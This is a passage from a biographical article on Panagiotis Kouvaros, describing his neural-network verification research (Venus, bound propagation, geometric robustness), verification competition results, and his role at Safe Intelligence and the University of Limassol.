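| Brightness | ±0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise in every pixel | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
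| Noise in every pixel | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

Venus solved every brightness and contrast problem but often failed on noise. A likely reason is that a brightness change has one unknown, while noise has a separate unknown for each of the 12,544 pixels. The table also leaves a wide gap between the noise level at which every image passed and the level at which none did. The network was much more robust when the researchers confined the noise to small areas around the 16 points.

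Many of the counterexamples looked the same to a person as the original image. The researchers concluded that the network would probably introduce errors into the position estimate, but they did not measure how large these errors would be. A point that moves by one pixel counts as a failure even if the final estimate hardly changes. The property also treats each point separately, whereas *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) presents a method that verifies all the points jointly.

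### Agents that contain neural networks

Kouvaros also combined this work with his earlier research on agents. With Michael Akintunde, Botoeva and Lomuscio, he studied neuro-symbolic agents, which perceive through a neural network and choose actions by explicit rules. A single wrong classification may do no harm in such a system, so its behaviour over many steps matters more.

For a fixed number of steps, the MILP method still works. The constraints for one step describe the network, the rule that selects an action and the action's effect on the environment. To check three steps, the researchers make three copies of these constraints, use the state at the end of each copy as the start of the next, and add the constraint that the system reaches an unsafe state. A solution is a run that reaches such a state, and if there is none, the system is safe for three steps. When the environment can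 respond in several ways, they can write a separate, smaller program for each path and solve them in parallel, which often finds errors that occur early.

Without a limit on the number of steps, even whether the system ever reaches a given state is undecidable. This is because the state can contain real numbers of unlimited precision, and the digits of one such number can store any amount of data. In binary, halving 0.101 gives 0.0101, which adds a digit at the front, and doubling removes it again. A ReLU network can perform this kind of arithmetic, so a system that applies one repeatedly can imitate any computer program. An algorithm that always determined whether such a system reaches a given state could therefore determine whether any program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

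### Which verifiers lead now

Venus is no longer among the leading verifiers. It did not enter the 2025 competition, where α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It did not enter in 2026 either. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, again list α,β-CROWN first, ahead of vibecheck, a new verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. α,β-CROWN had won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues in *Clip-and-Verify*.

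Like Venus, α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound, but it does most of its computation without a general-purpose solver. It encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines and adjusts their slopes to get the tightest limits on the network's output. When it splits a node, it includes the node's new state directly in the calculation of these limits. These calculations run efficiently on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN uses a MILP solver only for smaller networks.

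Botoeva has moved in the same direction. She and Max Peeperkorn, both at the University of Kent, entered a new verifier called Bright in the 2026 competition and came seventh. Bright uses graphics processors to calculate bounds and can pass difficult subproblems to a MILP solver.

The ACAS Xu problems took Venus about five and a half hours in 2020. MathWorks now uses them in a worked example for MATLAB users, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

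Kouvaros and Lomuscio still use Venus in research. With two engineers at the aircraft company Joby Aviation, they adapted it to check whether a network's answer stays the same when the camera moves, which changes the perspective of the whole image. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which works for flat objects such as road signs and runways. The researchers used it to find weaknesses in several of the competition's networks and in a network that recognises runways.

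## Safe Intelligence, Limassol and his stated views, 2021–2026

In 2022, Kouvaros began working for Safe Intelligence, which sells the kind of verification he had developed at Imperial. A year later he left Imperial for a university post in Cyprus, which he combines with his work for the company.

### His part in the company

Companies House, the UK's register of companies, lists Lomuscio as a director of Safe Intelligence Limited from 20 July 2021. Lomuscio is the only founder named in Imperial's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, by David Silverman, and in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to deliver advanced validation for reliable AI* (2025), by the company's lead investor, Amadeus Capital Partners.

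In his first-person staff profile at the University of Limassol, *Dr Panagiotis Kouvaros*, Kouvaros calls himself "a co-founder and Research Consultant" of Safe Intelligence. He doesn't mention founding the company in his curriculum vitae, where he gives his job there since 2022 as senior research engineer and verification lead. A copy of the company's team page, *Making AI safe and secure*, lists him as principal research scientist and doesn't call anyone a founder, not even Lomuscio.

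The different job titles may date from different years. Whether Kouvaros co-founded the company is harder to settle. His absence from the register of directors proves little, because such a register does not show who founded a company. The investor database Parsers VC credits "four world-leading researchers", who could include him, but it names none of them and dates the company to 2022, a year too late. His claim to be a co-founder is plausible but rests mainly on his own profile. The evidence that he has held a senior technical role since 2022 is stronger.

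Kouvaros had also been a research consultant at one of Lomuscio's companies, Safe.AI Ltd, in 2019 and 2020, while he was a research associate at Imperial. Lomuscio became a director of Safe.AI on 4 December 2018, according to Companies House.

Kouvaros writes in his CV that part of his work implements several core components of Safe Intelligence's verification engine. He does not name the components, but several of his recent papers list the company as one of his affiliations and concern the calculations that a verification engine has to perform.

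### What Safe Intelligence sells

The company raised £4.15 million in seed funding in February 2025. Amadeus Capital Partners led the round, joined by OTB Ventures and an existing investor, Vsquared Ventures. Lomuscio is chief technology officer. The chief executive is Steven Willmott, who has a doctorate in AI and previously founded the software company 3scale.

Safe Intelligence offers command-line tools and a platform that check neural networks and decision trees, which are simpler models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The models can work with images or tables of data. The software looks for small changes to the input that would alter a model's answer, then tries to make the model more robust to them. A bank, for example, could check whether an unusual combination of details in a loan application would change the decision. Silverman gives the example of an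 autopilot landing at sunset, where the software covers the full range of lighting a sunset could create instead of one particular sunset.

These descriptions come from the company, its investor and its parent university. Amadeus Capital Partners also claims that more sophisticated models are more likely to contain such weaknesses, but gives no data.

In 2026 the company opened early access to Spec27, a product for AI agents and other applications built on language models. The customer writes a machine-readable specification of how the application should behave, and Spec27 generates tests from it. Willmott, in *Spec27*, explains that language models and the range of their possible inputs are very large, and that customers often have no access to the underlying model. Spec27 therefore works from the outside, through the same access points as an ordinary user. In a conference talk, *Spec-Driven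 Testing for Agents With A Brain the Size of A Planet* (2026), he argues that evaluation datasets alone are not enough for AI agents, and that a written specification stays useful when the customer changes the model.

Spec27 tests only a sample of cases, so it does not do formal verification. The proof methods Kouvaros works on require access to a network's internal settings, and his published results are for models much smaller than the leading language models.

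### Limassol and the aims he set out in 2023

Kouvaros became an assistant professor in the University of Limassol's Technology and Innovation School in 2023. His subject is artificial intelligence and data science, and he co-directs a master's programme in computer science and business technologies. He served on the programme committees of several large AI conferences in 2023 and 2024.

One of these conferences, IJCAI, invited him to give an Early Career Spotlight talk in 2023. In the accompanying overview, Kouvaros argues that AI systems are fragile and that people cannot easily interpret how they reach their answers, which holds back their use where safety is critical. He adds that the risks grow when many such systems interact, and concludes that methods to verify them before deployment are urgently needed.

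He considers scale the main obstacle. He reports that in four years Venus went from handling networks with a few thousand nodes to networks with millions, but says this is still not enough for systems such as autonomous vehicles. He also says verification should cover more kinds of property, including robustness to changes that are meaningful to people, and more kinds of system, including neuro-symbolic agents in groups of any size.

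His argument is about whether a system does what its designers intended. Formal verification addresses fragility directly but opacity only in part, because a proof that a network's answer stays the same doesn't necessarily explain why the network gives that answer. There is no known interview or post in which Kouvaros discusses wider AI risks, such as losing control of advanced systems.

### Any number of agents with neural networks

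His papers since 2023 follow these aims closely. The first combined his two earlier lines of research, on systems with any number of agents and on agents with neural networks. Verifying a swarm of drones that recognise obstacles with a neural network requires both.

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024), by Kouvaros, Botoeva and Cosmo De Bonis-Campbell, introduced a model of multi-agent systems in which every agent is a copy of one neuro-symbolic template and the number of copies is not fixed. De Bonis-Campbell was Botoeva's colleague at the University of Kent.

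Kouvaros and colleagues considered how to verify that a property holds for any number of agents, and how to identify emergent properties, which appear only once a system has enough agents. For example, two robots might be unable to surround an object while any group of six or more can. The specifications cover only a limited number of steps, because without such a limit the problem is undecidable even for a fixed number of neuro-symbolic agents. To handle an unlimited number of agents, they used a simplified model, as Kouvaros had done in his doctoral work.

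### Faster bound propagation

The next paper, *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2025), addressed scale with a faster way to do bound propagation, the layer-by-layer calculation of limits on the values that a network's nodes can take. Many verifiers spend much of their time on this calculation, so a faster version could help all of them. Kouvaros wrote the paper with Benedikt Brückner and Patrick Henriksen, who both worked at Safe Intelligence, and with Lomuscio.

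The paper's example is a small network with two inputs, v and w, each between −1 and 1. It calculates, in order:

- s = v + w and t = v − w
- a = max(0, s) and b = max(0, t)
- c = a + b and d = a − b
- p = max(0, c) and q = max(0, d)
- e = p + q and f = −p − q

Two more ReLU nodes then receive e and f. The verifier needs limits on e and f to determine whether these last nodes are stable.

The method that needs less computation works forwards from the inputs. Both s and t lie between −2 and 2, so a and b lie between 0 and 2. These ranges alone only show that c is at most 4. The method gets a tighter limit by keeping formulas as well as ranges. If x lies between −2 and 2, then max(0, x) is at most x/2 + 1. So a is at most (v + w)/2 + 1 and b is at most (v − w)/2 + 1. When these are added, w cancels out, leaving c ≤ v + 2. This gives c ≤ 3, though the true maximum is 2.

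Since c is never negative, its ReLU node is stable and p = c. But d can be positive or negative, so the method must again estimate q with a straight line. In the end it can only show that f is at least −5, while the true minimum is −4. Part of the error arises because the method assumes that b is as large as possible when it bounds c = a + b and as small as possible when it bounds d = a − b, although b cannot be both at once.

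Back-substitution reduces this error by starting from f and working back to the inputs. Replacing p with c and q with its upper limit d/2 + 1 gives

f ≥ −c − d/2 − 1

Replacing c and d with a + b and a − b then gives

f ≥ −3a/2 − b/2 − 1

The two contributions from b now partly cancel. Carrying the substitution through to the inputs gives f ≥ −v − w/2 − 3, so f is at least −4.5. This is a tighter bound than −5, but it takes more work because every node needs its own chain of substitutions back to the inputs.

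The new method looks for nodes whose chains it can cut short. At each step back, it fills in the unfinished formula with the limits that the forward method has already found. In the example, the first step gives e = p + q. The forward method has shown that neither p nor q is ever negative, so e is never negative either, and its ReLU node is always active. The node passes e on unchanged, so a more precise limit on e would make no difference. The method therefore drops e and continues with f alone. Dropping such nodes saves time without making the final limits any less precise.

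There is no real saving in a network this small, because the forward method would already have found that e is never negative. The benefit comes in deeper networks, where an unfinished formula taken several steps back includes cancellations like the one for b, so it can show that a node is stable when the forward method could not.

These extra checks also take time, roughly in proportion to m × k × the number of inputs, where m is the number of nodes in the layer being checked and k is the number in the layer the method has worked back to. Before each check, Kouvaros and colleagues estimate how many nodes it would remove, and run it only if they expect it to save more time than it takes. The method works best when few things can vary, as with a change in brightness.

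They compared the new method with standard back-substitution on four image networks. Three tests used changes in brightness, and the one on the CIFAR-10 network used lighting that varies smoothly across the image. Each test covered four or five sizes of change:

| Network | Parameters | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyYOLO | 92,000 | 51% less time | 1% less time |
| CIFAR-10 network | 363,000 | 16% less time | 18% more time |
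| ResNet18 | 11.7 million | 39% less time | 2% less time |
| ResNet34 | 21.8 million | 35% less time | 1% less time |

The researchers summarise this as a gain of up to 40 per cent on large networks and little or none on small ones. TinyYOLO is an exception, as the new method halved its time at one size of change but saved less than 5 per cent at the other three. Without the estimate of time spent and saved, ResNet34 showed no gain and ResNet18 gained at most 9 per cent.

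The savings on the two ResNets were large only for very small changes in brightness, of 0.0001 or less. At 0.001 the savings were 16 and 5 per cent, and at 0.01 they almost disappeared. Larger changes make the limits wider, so fewer nodes are stable and the method can remove less.

The researchers also added the method to Venus to see whether it speeds up complete verification. They report a time saving of up to 27 per cent on ResNet18, but the times they list, 9,243 and 6,915 seconds, give 25 per cent.

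### Rotated images and moving cameras

Kouvaros had worked on shifted and scaled images since 2018. When an image rotates, each pixel's value follows an irregular curve. A pixel near the edge of a white digit may turn from black to white and then to grey. Verifiers that use linear constraints can't work with such a curve directly, so they need straight lines that stay above and below it.

Earlier methods used a fixed range for each pixel, or one sloping line above the curve and one below. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used several lines on each side, which follow the curve more closely. Ben Batten was at Imperial, and his co-authors included Kouvaros and Lomuscio.

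Their method first calculates the pixel's value at sampled angles and fits lines to these points. A line that stays below the curve at every sampled angle may still cross it in between, so the method calculates how large the error could be using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the gap between the line and the curve can change. Suppose the line touches the curve at two angles one degree apart, and the gap can change by at most 0.1 per degree. The line can then be at most 0.05 above the curve between them. If this limit on the error is too loose, the method divides the interval and repeats the calculation. Finally, it lowers the line by the largest possible error, so that the line is certain to stay below the whole curve.

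The constraints therefore hold for every angle in the range, including angles the researchers never sampled. Batten and colleagues report that their method settled up to 32 per cent more cases than existing approaches on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The 2026 work with Joby Aviation extended this method to a moving camera. Durand and colleagues presented it at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. They also made the existing algorithm up to 89 per cent faster on rotated images and its limits up to 7 per cent tighter.

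Few of the networks that Durand and colleagues tested were robust to camera movement. When the camera turned sideways by up to five degrees, they proved 25 per cent of the MNIST images and 7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images robust. They proved none of the traffic sign images robust to any of six kinds of movement, although 178 of these checks ran out of time. For the network that recognises runways, they proved only 16 per cent of images robust when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and 1 per cent when it rotated by up to one degree.

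These figures are lower limits on the networks' robustness. The lines still allow some pixel values that no real camera movement would produce, so a network may be robust on an image even without a proof. Scale also remained a problem, with verification taking an average of 8 seconds on MNIST but 5,324 seconds (nearly an hour and a half) on the traffic signs.

In *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) accepted a weaker guarantee in order to validate much larger networks. An image can change in several ways at once, such as in angle, scale and position. Their method, H²V, runs a single curve through the whole space of these changes, so it searches in only one dimension. It estimates how quickly the result can change along the curve and uses that estimate to rule out failures between the points it has checked.

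The search can in theory miss the worst case and wrongly report that a network is robust. The researchers identify conditions under which this cannot happen. Outside these conditions, a positive result is evidence rather than proof, which may be why they call the method "validation". They found no incorrect results on a large set of standard problems. They also applied the method to ResNet152, to vision transformers (a newer kind of image network) and to networks that classify video.

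The company says it has used this approach on image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, according to the developer conference organizer AI Engineer. The largest would be about 14 times the size of ResNet34, the largest network in the back-substitution paper, but the guarantee is weaker unless the conditions are met.
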